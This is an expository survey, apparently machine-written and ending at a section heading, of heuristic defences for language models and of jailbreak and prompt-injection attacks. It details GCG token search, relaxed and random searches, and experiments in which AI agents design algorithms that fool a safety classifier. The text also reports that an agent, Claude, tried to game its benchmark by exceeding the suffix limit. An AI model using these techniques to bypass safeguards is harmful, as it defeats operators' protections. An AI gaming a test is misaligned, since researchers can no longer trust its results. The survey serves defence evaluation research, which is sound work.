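# Heuristic defences of language models against white-box and gray-box attacks

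## The question and the kinds of access an attacker can have

A heuristic defence of a language model is a safeguard supported by experiments or plausible reasoning, but not by a proof that it holds against every attack of a stated kind. Common examples are filters that reject text to which a language model assigns low probability, programs that paraphrase a request before it reaches the model, and detectors, which are separate models that classify inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. A few defences instead have a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the system's decision.

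Researchers who can see the whole system usually get past its heuristic defences. It is less clear how well these defences work against an attacker who can see only part of the system. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, suggested that they may be worth having in that case, because it is hard to search text for a successful attack and harder still to find one that also evades the defence. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which parts of the system the attacker can see.

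### Terms, with a harmless example

Suppose a cooking website runs an assistant that its developers have trained never to write limericks. A user who finds a wording that gets it to write one has found a jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Now suppose a user asks for a summary of a recipe page, and a stranger has slipped a line into the page that asks for a limerick. If the assistant obeys that line, the stranger has succeeded with a prompt injection, an instruction that a third party hides in material the model reads in order to divert it from the user's task. The third party may never see the conversation. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt injection as an attack in which the model receives trusted and untrusted text joined together and follows the untrusted part.

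Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the logarithm of that number is the token's log-probability. An attacker who wants the reply to begin "Here is a limerick" can therefore ask how probable that opening is. For an input x and a wanted reply of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

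P(reply | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

loss(x) = −log P(reply | x)

If the four words are four tokens with probabilities 0.02, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the opening has probability 0.0072 and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 4.93. Nearly four fifths of that loss comes from the first token, since a model that has written "Here" tends to continue with the rest of the opening. The attacker uses a search program to find a suffix, a short run of tokens appended to the prompt, that lowers the loss. A suffix that raises the first token's probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged reduces the loss to 1.71.

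A low loss doesn't guarantee that an attack worked, because the assistant might write "Here is a limerick" and then apologise. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempted goals that the attack achieves as judged by a stated test. The rate depends on what they count. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in two ways. For its automated search, the rate is the share of scenarios in which the program found a working attack within 800 queries. For individual challenges in its human competition, it is the share of submissions that worked. If one submission in fifty worked against a scenario, that scenario would score 2% by the second measure and 100% by the first.

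### What "gray-box" runs together

Authors mostly agree on the two ends of the scale of attacker access. A white-box attacker knows the parameters (the numbers set by training) of the model and its defence, knows how both work, and can compute gradients, which indicate how the loss would respond to small changes in the input. A reply-only attacker can only send inputs and read the text replies, which many papers call black-box access. Authors use "gray-box", the term for the middle of the scale, to mean three different things.

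When a detector screens the cooking assistant's inputs, an attacker's access can vary in three independent ways. The attacker may or may not have the parameters of the assistant and of the detector. The attacker may or may not know that there is a detector, what kind it is and how its makers trained it. And each query may return only a refusal, or a refusal together with the detector's confidence that the input was unsafe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for auditors: besides black-, grey- and white-box access, it describes "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation, source code and training data. An auditor can have many of these materials without access to the parameters. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, likewise lists an attacker's knowledge and capabilities under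 separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks.

The settings in three of the papers come out as follows.

| Setting, in the authors' own terms | Parameters | Design of the defence | Feedback from each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, white-box | all available | known | everything, gradients included |
| Jain and colleagues, gray-box | language model and key parts of the defence hidden | not fixed | not fixed |
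| Nasr and colleagues, white-box | all available | known | internal states and gradients |
| Nasr and colleagues, black-box with logits | hidden | assumed known | scores for every possible token or class |
| Nasr and colleagues, black-box, generation only | hidden | assumed known | final text or label |
| Labunets and colleagues, graybox | hidden | vendor's details unpublished | a number resembling the loss |

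An attacker who can read log-probabilities from an interface but cannot see the model's parameters counts as "graybox" for Labunets and colleagues and "black-box" for Nasr and colleagues. Jain and colleagues define their gray-box attacker by what stays hidden, so the label covers both someone who receives a score for every query and someone who sees only refusals. The first can tell whether changing a word helped a little, while the second often learns only that the attempt failed. A claim that a defence holds up "in the gray-box setting" is therefore hard to test until its author states what feedback the attacker gets.

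An attacker's access can vary on all three scales even within one paper. Nasr and colleagues generally assume an attacker who knows the defence's design, and the attack model they trained by reinforcement learning received the method section of each defence's paper. When their search program attacked detectors, it received the detector's confidence score and verdict. Their human contestants did not know that a defence might be present, but they had fairly generous feedback because they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it ran.

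Of the three, feedback is the easiest for an operator to change later, whereas a published design cannot be withdrawn. Labunets and colleagues used a number from a Google service for customising models, and Google restricted that service in early April 2025, some months after they reported the problem.

The broad sense of gray-box is still useful. It covers any attacker who knows or observes part of the system but lacks the parameters of at least one key part. The term describes what the attacker could use, but a given attack may not use it, so attacks are also classed as static or adaptive. A static attack is a fixed text made without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that defence. Someone who holds every parameter of a system can still paste in an existing jailbreak, and such a test is white-box only nominally, because the attack makes no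 use of the parameters.

### What image research learned

The practice of demanding white-box tests comes from work on image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier misclassifies it. By 2017, defences meant to classify such pictures correctly had mostly failed, and several groups were trying to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection schemes from seven papers and considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew it completely, and one who knew the scheme and its training procedure but did not have the trained detector.

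One of the schemes retrained the classifier with an extra category for adversarial pictures. It caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's attacks on handwritten digits. The fully informed attacker beat it every time, with an average alteration of 2.26 (a distance summed over all the pixels), compared with 2.05 for the undefended classifier. For the attacker without parameters, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in two, built a copy of the defended model from one half, attacked the copy, and tried the resulting pictures on a model built from the other half. The pictures worked on the second model in 98% of cases. The average alteration was 5.3, against 5.1 for the same procedure on undefended models. Hiding the parameters therefore more than doubled the alteration the attacker needed, but the defence itself contributed almost none of that increase.

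The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of loss. The defence that held out best ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and treated disagreement between the runs as a sign of tampering. Against a first loss, which merged the classifier and detector into a single score, the defence still caught 60% of attacks. That result alone would have made it look respectable. But a second loss, which rewarded agreement on the wrong answer across many random versions of the classifier, succeeded 98% of the time. The researchers still counted this defence as the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, because fooling it required much larger changes to the pictures.

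Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then found a general reason why weak defences can appear robust. Attacks on image models follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. A defence can spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial images, so the attack fails to find them. It may insert a step that has no usable slope, add randomness, or chain together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference as robust to white-box attack, but without a proof, seven relied on this effect. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. For four of the defences, used alone, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

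Their repair for the first kind of obstacle is simple. Many defences clean the picture before classifying it, and a good cleaning step barely changes the picture. The attacker runs the picture through the cleaning step as usual, then computes the gradient as though that step had done nothing. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the approximation is good enough for the attack to work over many iterations.

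*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose creators had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had undergone such tests, and weakened every one. A common fault in the original tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

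Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that dates from 1883, holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to machine learning even where the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, because they consider it unreasonable to assume that the defence's algorithm will stay hidden. They allow some secrets, as cryptographers allow keys, provided that the defender can easily replace a leaked secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each query meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, since an attacker who can work out the original output can subtract it from the one returned to recover the vector.

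Model parameters do not fit these conditions well. Retraining after a leak is fairly easy for a small detector but not for a large language model. An attacker also seldom needs to extract the parameters themselves. Carlini and Wagner needed only a copy that behaved similarly, which they built without querying the defended model.

### Why more access cannot hurt

A white-box attacker can use any attack that requires less access, including those that need only the model's replies, so at equal effort the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best of these. If an experiment finds the reverse, the white-box attack is flawed. Athalye and colleagues list this result among the signs of obfuscated gradients, and Carlini and colleagues recommend for this reason running at least one attack that uses no gradients and comparing the results image by image. Tramèr and colleagues found that,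 for some losses, attacks using only the model's output scores or only its decisions did better than following the gradient, even though the gradient was available.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner reasoned that if a white-box attack fails, an attack with less access will fail as well. This is true of the best possible white-box attack, but nobody has that attack, and the one somebody ran may have stalled. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) also warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five known signs of gradient obfuscation as a sufficient test, although some cases do not show them.

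The difference between an attacker's access and the strength of the attack matters more for text than it did for images. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. A defence that survives a gradient attack by someone who has all the model's parameters may therefore fail against someone who has none of them. The white-box result is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, and possibly a loose one.

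### The suggestion of 2023

Jain and colleagues knew this history and tested whether it carries over to language models. They tried several standard defences against GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a method published earlier in 2023 that uses gradients to propose token swaps and keeps the best one tested. Filtering and rewriting the input worked much better than similar defences had for images. They conclude that heuristic defences that make optimisation difficult in gray-box settings "may have value in the language setting", for either of two reasons.

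One is the amount of computation that discrete search takes. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction given by the gradient, but can only swap a token for another token, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap might help, so the program has to try many. An attack on an image classifier can succeed with a single gradient computation, whereas GCG needs thousands of model evaluations. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, and a single attack text could take hours on several graphics processors. They therefore propose limiting the attacker's computing budget. Image research had limited the size of the alteration instead, but nobody inspects a chatbot's input to see whether it looks natural. They set the budget at 513,000 model evaluations over two models, or roughly two runs of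 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. If an attack already takes this much computation, a defence that multiplies the amount is useful even when it can be beaten.

The other reason is that the attacker has few degrees of freedom. An adaptive attacker must satisfy the model and the defence at once, so the loss needs extra terms. The suffix must produce the target output and also look like ordinary prose to the filter. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers to adjust, and some combination of them nearly always meets both goals, but a suffix of twenty tokens offers only twenty choices. In the experiments, the optimiser could not make the suffix more probable while keeping the jailbreak working.

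The two reasons are connected. An attacker who needs more freedom can use a longer suffix, but each added token multiplies the number of possible suffixes while the compute budget stays fixed, and Jain and colleagues point out that the longer search may do no better. With images, more room always helps the attacker, because the larger search takes no more compute. Freedom is scarce in text partly because search takes so much compute, so a much better search program would weaken both reasons.

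They also argue that gray-box robustness is the right practical goal and white-box robustness only an aspiration. The parameters of industrial systems such as ChatGPT are generally secret. Where parameters are public, they argue, a defence has little to protect, because many open models have no safety training, and an attacker can remove it from those that do by further training, without needing an adversarial suffix. This argument holds for jailbreaks, which were their subject, but not for prompt injection. The stranger who edits the recipe page cannot retrain the website's assistant, but can study an identical copy if the website runs a model with public parameters.

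Jain and colleagues name two systems as precedents. Apple's Face ID unlocks a phone by its owner's face, and YouTube's Content ID finds copyrighted material in uploads. They write that both owe much of their security to the secrecy of their parameters, but cite no source for this. The examples illustrate that companies rely on hidden parameters, but don't show how much protection this provides.

Part of their case concerns research more than protection. In image work, they say, defences that fail white-box tests have little value because there is nothing left to learn from them, and for language there still is. They do not predict that the advantage will last; text optimisers might improve quickly or might not. They close with five open questions, here in paraphrase:

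1. Which defences can operators deploy reliably with little harm to ordinary use?
2. Do adaptive attacks that get past these defences transfer, in the gray-box setting, from a surrogate model (one the attacker controls) to the target?
3. Are there workable approximations to adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks made during its own training?
4. Can theory put a lower bound on the computation an attack needs against a given gray-box defence, and so guarantee a level of safety?
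5. Can researchers build much better optimisers for discrete text?

They call the last the most important, since a yes would return language models to something like the position of image classifiers.

### The opposing view

Nasr and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker available. Citing Kerckhoffs, they assume that this attacker knows the defence's design, adapts to it and has ample computing power. They don't think the attacker's budget should limit the test, since their stated aim is to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They accept that computational difficulty can protect a system, as it protects encrypted messages, but only if an attack would require computing power beyond current technology. A defence that can be broken by running a cluster of graphics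 processors for 24 hours does not qualify. They report breaking twelve published defences under these conditions, most of them with success rates above 90%.

Some of the disagreement is about what "useful" should mean. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers, which is close to what Jain and colleagues hoped for, and a website worried only about casual misuse could reasonably settle for that. But the disagreement is also partly factual. Both of the reasons given in 2023 concern programs that search over tokens. The attackers Nasr and colleagues consider also include people who write persuasive sentences, and language models that draft and revise hundreds of them. People can write such sentences without computing gradients, and a well-formed sentence already passes for ordinary prose.

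## How attacks search over tokens, and how well they do it now

Jain and colleagues based their suggestion on the weakness of the programs that search for attack texts. Those programs use gradients, as attacks on images do, but gradients guide a search over text much less well.

A picture is a list of numbers, and changing each one slightly still gives a picture. An attacker can therefore shift all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss, compute the gradient again, and repeat. Because the steps are short, the loss changes by about as much as the gradient predicts.

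Tokens come from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot change one slightly. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers that stands for the token in all later calculations. An attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers, but following it leads to a vector that matches no token and so cannot be entered as text. The nearest real tokens may be so far away that the gradient's prediction no longer holds. Early attackers therefore worked mostly by hand, according to Jain and colleagues. Optimisation first succeeded on models that accept images alongside text, because the attacker could adjust the pixels and leave the text unchanged.

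### GCG step by step

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which most later search programs modify. The paper's wanted replies were openings that agree to the request and repeat it, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about soup" for the cooking website's assistant.

The search targets only the opening of the response because many different continuations would satisfy the attacker. If the request is for a limerick, for example, the attacker doesn't need a particular one. The target has to be longer than the first word, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes "Sure" likely. Each step of the search changes one token of the suffix to try to lower the loss for the chosen opening.

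1. *Gradient.* The program writes each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the token in use. Multiplying this list by the model's embedding table gives the token's embedding. The multiplication works equally well on fractions, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry, including those for tokens that are not in the suffix. One backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, yields them all.
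2. *Linear estimate.* Write g(i, v) for the gradient's entry for token v at position i. If the program replaced the current token u with v, the loss would change by roughly g(i, v) − g(i, u). This would be exact if the loss ran in a straight line from one embedding to the other.
3. *Shortlist.* At each position the program keeps the tokens with the lowest estimates, usually 256 of them.
4. *Trials.* It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model forward on each resulting suffix to find the true loss.
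5. *Greedy choice.* It makes the swap with the lowest true loss and starts again from the new suffix.

With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, each step has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The program shortlists 5,120 of them, tests 512 of those, and makes one swap.

Most of this existed before 2023. AutoPrompt (2020) also used gradients to propose swaps, but it picked one position in advance and tested replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of trials over all positions. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make Vicuna, an open model, produce an exact string. GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings, AutoPrompt on 25, and PEZ and GBDA, which relied more heavily on gradients, on none.

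### A search with three tokens

Suppose a toy model knows four tokens, each with an embedding of a single number: "soup" is 0, "song" is 1, "verse" is 2 and "drum" is 4. The attacker wants it to reply "limerick". For a suffix whose three tokens have the embeddings a, b and c, the loss is

loss = 0.3 + 0.6(a − 1)² + 0.25(b − 2)² + 0.1(c − 1)²

The search starts from "soup soup soup", where the loss is 2.0 and "limerick" has a probability of 13.5%. The gradient of the loss is −1.2 at the first position, −1.0 at the second and −0.2 at the third. Since the embedding of "soup" is 0, the linear estimate of the change in loss from any swap is the gradient at that position times the new token's embedding. Each cell below gives the estimated change in the loss, then the actual change.

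| New token | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| song | −1.2, −0.6 | −1.0, −0.75 | −0.2, −0.1 |
| verse | −2.4, 0 | −2.0, −1.0 | −0.4, 0 |
| drum | −4.8, +4.8 | −4.0, 0 | −0.8, +0.8 |

Of the nine swaps, "drum" in the first position has the lowest estimated loss, −2.8. A negative loss is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The swap actually raises the loss to 6.8 and leaves "limerick" with a probability of about 0.1%. The best swap, "verse" in the second position, ranks fourth by estimated loss. The estimate's error grows with the square of the distance. In the first position, it is 0.6 for "song", 2.4 for "verse" and 9.6 for "drum".

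GCG can handle this because it uses the estimates only to choose the shortlist. With two tokens shortlisted per position, the program tests "drum" and "verse" in all three positions. Putting "verse" in the second lowers the loss to 1.0, which raises the probability of "limerick" to 37%.

But the shortlist left out "song", the only token that would lower the loss in the first or third position. The next shortlist omits it too, and none of the available swaps lowers the loss. A program that accepted only improvements would stop here. GCG makes the best swap it has tested even if the loss doesn't fall, so it may move to "verse verse soup", where the loss is still 1.0. From there, the gradient in the first position favours smaller numbers, "song" gets onto the shortlist, and the loss falls to 0.4.

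In a real model, the effect of a token depends on its neighbours, so one swap can undo the benefit of an earlier one. The embeddings also have thousands of dimensions in which the search can go wrong.

### The size of the search space

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, strings of twenty tokens, so many that no computer could test a noticeable fraction of them. A standard GCG run tests 256,000, with 512 trials at each of 500 steps.

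The attacker doesn't need one particular string, so the search is easier than the figure of 10⁹⁰ suggests. Nobody knows how many of those strings would work against a given model, but GCG's success on small open models implies that there are a great many, and that reducing the loss leads towards them often enough for the search to find one. Defenders would like to know how many trials the search needs, which depends on how well each step of the program works.

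### Which steps have improved

The 2026 revision of *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the linear estimate ranks swaps in real models. It compared the estimated order of tokens already on GCG's shortlist with their true order, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Over 640 samples, the coefficient was 0.044. Because the test covered only the shortlist, the gradient may still be useful for picking 256 candidates out of 32,000, but it barely predicts the true order among those 256.

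Based on the pattern in the toy example, Li and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the old and new embeddings, which raises the agreement to 0.285. Because the ranking is then somewhat better, it makes sense to test the top candidates more often, whereas GCG draws evenly from the shortlist. They also record the suffixes already tried, since about 6% of GCG's trials were repeats. They report that their method needs 32,000 trials, compared with 256,000 for GCG, and has an average success rate of 78.1% on five open models.

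A related fault is that the estimate can score a long move at a poor angle above a shorter one that goes almost straight downhill, because it multiplies how closely a swap follows the downhill direction by how far it moves. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first keeps the candidates with the best angle, then favours those with a larger predicted drop. In a test of each component, this raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620.

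The larger gain in the same test came from changing the loss to better track what the attackers wanted, not from improving the search. A model may write the wanted opening and then refuse, so Xu and colleagues collected refusals from the target model and added a term that makes them less likely to follow the opening. They also dropped wording that an earlier attack had included in its target to try to make the model admit that its answer was harmful. Together, these changes raised success from 65% to 100% and cut the average number of steps to 261. Adding another term, which penalises harmless continuations, cut the average to 243.

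An approximate gradient can guide the search about as well as an exact one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues at Spotify, 2026) uses a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass, so the attack needs no backward pass. It still tests the proposed token swaps on the true loss. On prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, success against Qwen2.5-3B was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. Against Llama-2-7B it was 19.4% and 17.2%. These differences are within the margin of error, but using predicted gradients roughly doubled the number of successful attacks per second. A suffix of random tokens, with no search, succeeded on 5.9% and 8.1% of the prompts respectively, so the search did raise the success rate. The method is still white-box,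 because fitting the formula requires true gradients from the same model.

### Mixing tokens and returning to real ones

Another family of attacks uses a continuous relaxation, which makes the problem continuous so that ordinary gradient descent applies. Each position in the suffix holds a mixture of tokens, for example 50% "soup" and 50% "verse", and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. The weights can change by tiny amounts, like the brightness of a pixel.

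After a relaxed search, the attacker still has to convert the result into real tokens, which can raise the loss. In the toy model, an even mixture of "soup" and "verse" has an embedding of 1, which is ideal for the first position, but rounding it to either token adds 0.6 to the loss. This increase is known as the projection gap, and it can erase most of the improvement that the search found between tokens.

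Methods differ mainly in how they push the mixtures towards single tokens. GBDA, which failed in the comparison by Zou and colleagues, uses Gumbel-softmax, which gives every token a score, adds random noise, and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the weight spreads, and when it is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that a low temperature makes each random draw look like a single token without making the underlying scores settle on one, so different draws can pick different tokens.

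Their own method takes a gradient step on the weights, then moves to the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. That correction tends to set many weights to exactly zero, and a second correction concentrates the rest on fewer tokens. In one run, about ten candidates per position remained out of some 65,000. After every step, the program rounds the mixture to real tokens, measures the true loss, and keeps the best suffix so far, so the final answer doesn't depend on where the search stops.

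After 60 seconds of computing per prompt on Vicuna, projected gradient descent had succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The four-point lead over GCG means little, because Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with half the usual number of trials per step due to memory limits, and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. More importantly, projected gradient descent could match GCG up to ten times faster, though it could take many steps to find a better suffix of real tokens.

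Counting refusal phrases can greatly overstate how often an attack succeeds. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tested one GCG suffix on Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on 76% of harmful prompts when judged by refusal phrases, but on none according to either of two classifiers that read the whole reply. The phrase count gave a 39% success rate even without a suffix. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found a smaller gap on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with success rates of 93.3% by refusal phrases and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies.

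Cakar and colleagues returned to Gumbel-softmax and gradually lowered the temperature, from 2.0 to 0.1 in the simpler of two schedules. The mixtures start loose enough for the search to explore and end close to real tokens, so rounding them changes little. On Llama-2-7B this method, Soft-GCG, did better than GCG and ran about 33 times faster, though the comparison used only one suffix per configuration and measured success with the phrase count. Adding GCG steps at the end didn't improve results, which suggests that little of the projection gap remained.

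### Searching without gradients

Random search needs only the value of the loss, not its gradient. It changes one or more tokens at random, runs the model to get the new loss, keeps the change if the loss has fallen, and repeats. Each trial takes less compute than a gradient step because there is no backward pass, but most random changes increase the loss.

The broadest comparison of the three approaches is in *Claudini* (2026), by researchers at institutes in Tübingen, Imperial College London and MATS, a research programme. They ran 33 published methods on the same task, making a model output ten random tokens with a 15-token suffix, and gave each method a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Random targets have no meaning that a clever phrase could exploit, so the task tests only the search. The researchers also tuned 25 of the methods on one model with Optuna, a program that tries out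 settings automatically. The table gives the average loss over five open models for some of the methods; lower is better.

| Method | How it searches | Original settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | GCG with altered gradients | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| TAO-Attack, swap rule only | swaps chosen by angle, then predicted drop | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| GCG | swaps from a gradient shortlist | 4.43 | 3.26 |
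| Projected gradient descent | mixtures of tokens | 4.44 | not reported |
| GBDA | mixtures of tokens, Gumbel-softmax | 11.01 | not reported |
| PRS | random search | 12.33 | not reported |

Random search (PRS) does poorly here even though each trial takes little compute, but the test put it at a disadvantage. PRS began as a jailbreak method with a carefully written prompt, a good starting suffix and a focus on the first word of the reply, and the researchers removed all of these to isolate the search. Its low rank is therefore weak evidence of how well it works as a jailbreak. The ranking also does not carry over to every defended system, because following the gradient can make an attack on some of them worse.

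Relaxation and token swaps perform about equally when both are done well. Tuning a method matters as much as inventing a new one. With better settings, the 2023 method GCG scores 3.26, about the same as the best of its descendants with their original settings. Faster-GCG needed an eighth of GCG's trials in Li and colleagues' experiments, but averaged about 10.8 on this task, far worse than GCG. The two groups may have used different versions of Faster-GCG, and forcing random tokens is not the same as getting a model to comply. But claims that one optimiser is several times better than another evidently depend a good deal on the test.

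### Agents that rewrite the attack

The comparison prepared for the main experiment in *Claudini*, in which AI agents (language models that can write and run programs) received the 33 methods and their results and tried to invent a better method. The agents wrote algorithms for finding suffixes rather than the suffixes themselves. Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, the agent read the existing code and scores, wrote a new algorithm, submitted it for testing under a fixed computing budget, and used the result to plan its next attempt.

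One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies a message as safe or unsafe under a safety policy it is given. The attack had to use a 30-token suffix to make the model skip its reasoning and declare a harmful message safe. The agents developed their algorithms on one harmful query, and the researchers tested those algorithms on 40 others.

The best algorithm from the agents' second run succeeded on 32 of the 40 test queries (80%), compared with 19 (48%) for I-GCG, the best earlier method. Earlier methods had reached a lower loss than this algorithm on the query used for development but a much higher one on the test queries, 0.91 at best against 0.23. An independent first run produced a quite different algorithm, which has a success rate of 75% in the main results but 40% in an appendix. The comparison also somewhat favours the new algorithms, because the researchers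 picked the most successful version from each run and their table shows no tuned versions of the earlier methods, but the gap between 80% and 48% is still wide.

More surprisingly, algorithms that the agents developed only on the random-token task, using three small models, also worked for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B. That model comes from a different family than the three and was trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The attack had to make it answer with one fixed word instead of carrying out the user's instruction. The agents' best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. On the 8B version, the best algorithm from Claude reached 84%, and the best from Kimi K2.6, another model used as an agent, reached 92%.

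Only the algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign. It ran a new search for every attack, with full access to the target model's gradients. All the successes in *Claudini* are white-box in this sense, including those against the safeguard model.

Another practical limit is that the program supplied tokens directly to the model. A real attacker would usually submit text, which the system divides into tokens by its own rules, so some of the suffixes would become different tokens and might stop working. The researchers did not require the algorithms to avoid this.

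#### What the agents contributed

Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. The best algorithm from the first safeguard run chooses token swaps the way TAO-Attack does and adds momentum from a method called MAC, so it follows a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one. The agent gave past gradients far more weight than they have in the original MAC.

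The second run, which produced the 80%, stayed closer to GCG. After testing single swaps, the program also tests combinations of the best two, the best three and so on up to seven, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. The agent took the idea of changing several tokens at once from an existing method, but its program chooses how many to combine by comparing losses. The program also periodically scrambles a few tokens of its best suffix and searches again from there.

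For random tokens, the agent combined a 2024 relaxation called ADC with I-GCG's way of rescaling gradients inside the model. ADC begins with broad mixtures of tokens and narrows them as the model gets more of the target right. Kimi K2.6 independently reached the same combination with different settings.

Most of the new ideas were ways to escape when the search stalled. One replaces tokens at random after a set number of steps without improvement. The periodic scrambling is another, although it applies iterated local search, a textbook technique more than twenty years old. The first safeguard run also introduced a schedule that changes two tokens at a time for most of the run and one at a time for the last fifth. The researchers saw no fundamentally new kind of algorithm.

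The agents depended heavily on the library of 33 methods. When Claude started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on random tokens was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. Late in the first safeguard run, Claude also tried to beat the test by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for lucky random starting points, and starting new runs from the results of old ones. This lowered the loss on the development query but didn't help on the others.

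The best new algorithms averaged 1.85 over the five models, against 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method, but they did not win on every model. On Llama-2-7B, the two best scored 4.17 and 4.49, no better than plain GCG (4.15) and worse than tuned GCG (3.05), even though the agent had used that model during development.

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated research, which is a form of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues had thought that such attacks could not be automated, and the experiments only partly contradict them. The agents automated the search for a low loss, but people chose the loss. In particular, the researchers realised that the safeguard model would be easier to fool if the attack made it skip its reasoning.

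### Large models

Until recently, results suggested that these attacks worked less well on larger models, which gave defenders some encouragement. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three models, and its success rate on harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 62.6% at half a billion parameters to 39.9% at one billion and 4.0% at 20 billion. Soft-GCG's success rate also fell across Google's Gemma 3 models, from 58% at one billion parameters to 34% at four billion and 0% at twelve billion.

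Both groups searched on small budgets. Tan and colleagues allowed 20,000 trials (200 steps of 100), less than a tenth of the original GCG budget. Cakar and colleagues add that Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the relaxed search harder regardless of the model's safety training. The three models in the GCG experiment each came from a different developer, so they differed in more than size.

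*Claudini* reports successful attacks on models of 20 and 70 billion parameters, which shows that size alone does not prevent a token search from succeeding. These results do not establish whether token search can reliably jailbreak large models, because both attacks targeted a short, fixed output, a verdict in one case and a word in the other. To get a long answer that a strict judge would call harmful, the attacker can specify only the opening and has to hope that the rest follows.

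### Can much better optimisers be built?

Jain and colleagues considered this question the most important, and for an attacker with white-box access the answer is now yes. With the same amount of compute, newer algorithms succeed where the best methods of a year or two earlier failed about half the time. Much of the improvement came from recombining and tuning published parts, which agents can now do, so there is little reason to think that the methods of 2026 are near a limit.

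The gains have not put language models in the same position as image classifiers, though Jain and colleagues expected more efficient attacks to do so. They estimated that attacking a language model took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking an image classifier. An eightfold saving in trials closes less than one order of magnitude of that gap, and the 33-fold speed-up reported for Soft-GCG closes about one and a half.

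Better search also weakens their argument that finding an attack takes too much computation, at least when the attacker has the parameters. It bears less directly on their other argument, about degrees of freedom, which concerned an attacker who must satisfy a model and a filter with the same few tokens. The *Claudini* experiments attacked a safeguard and a language model separately, and did not search for a single suffix that would get past both.

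## Filters, and the difficulty of fooling model and filter together

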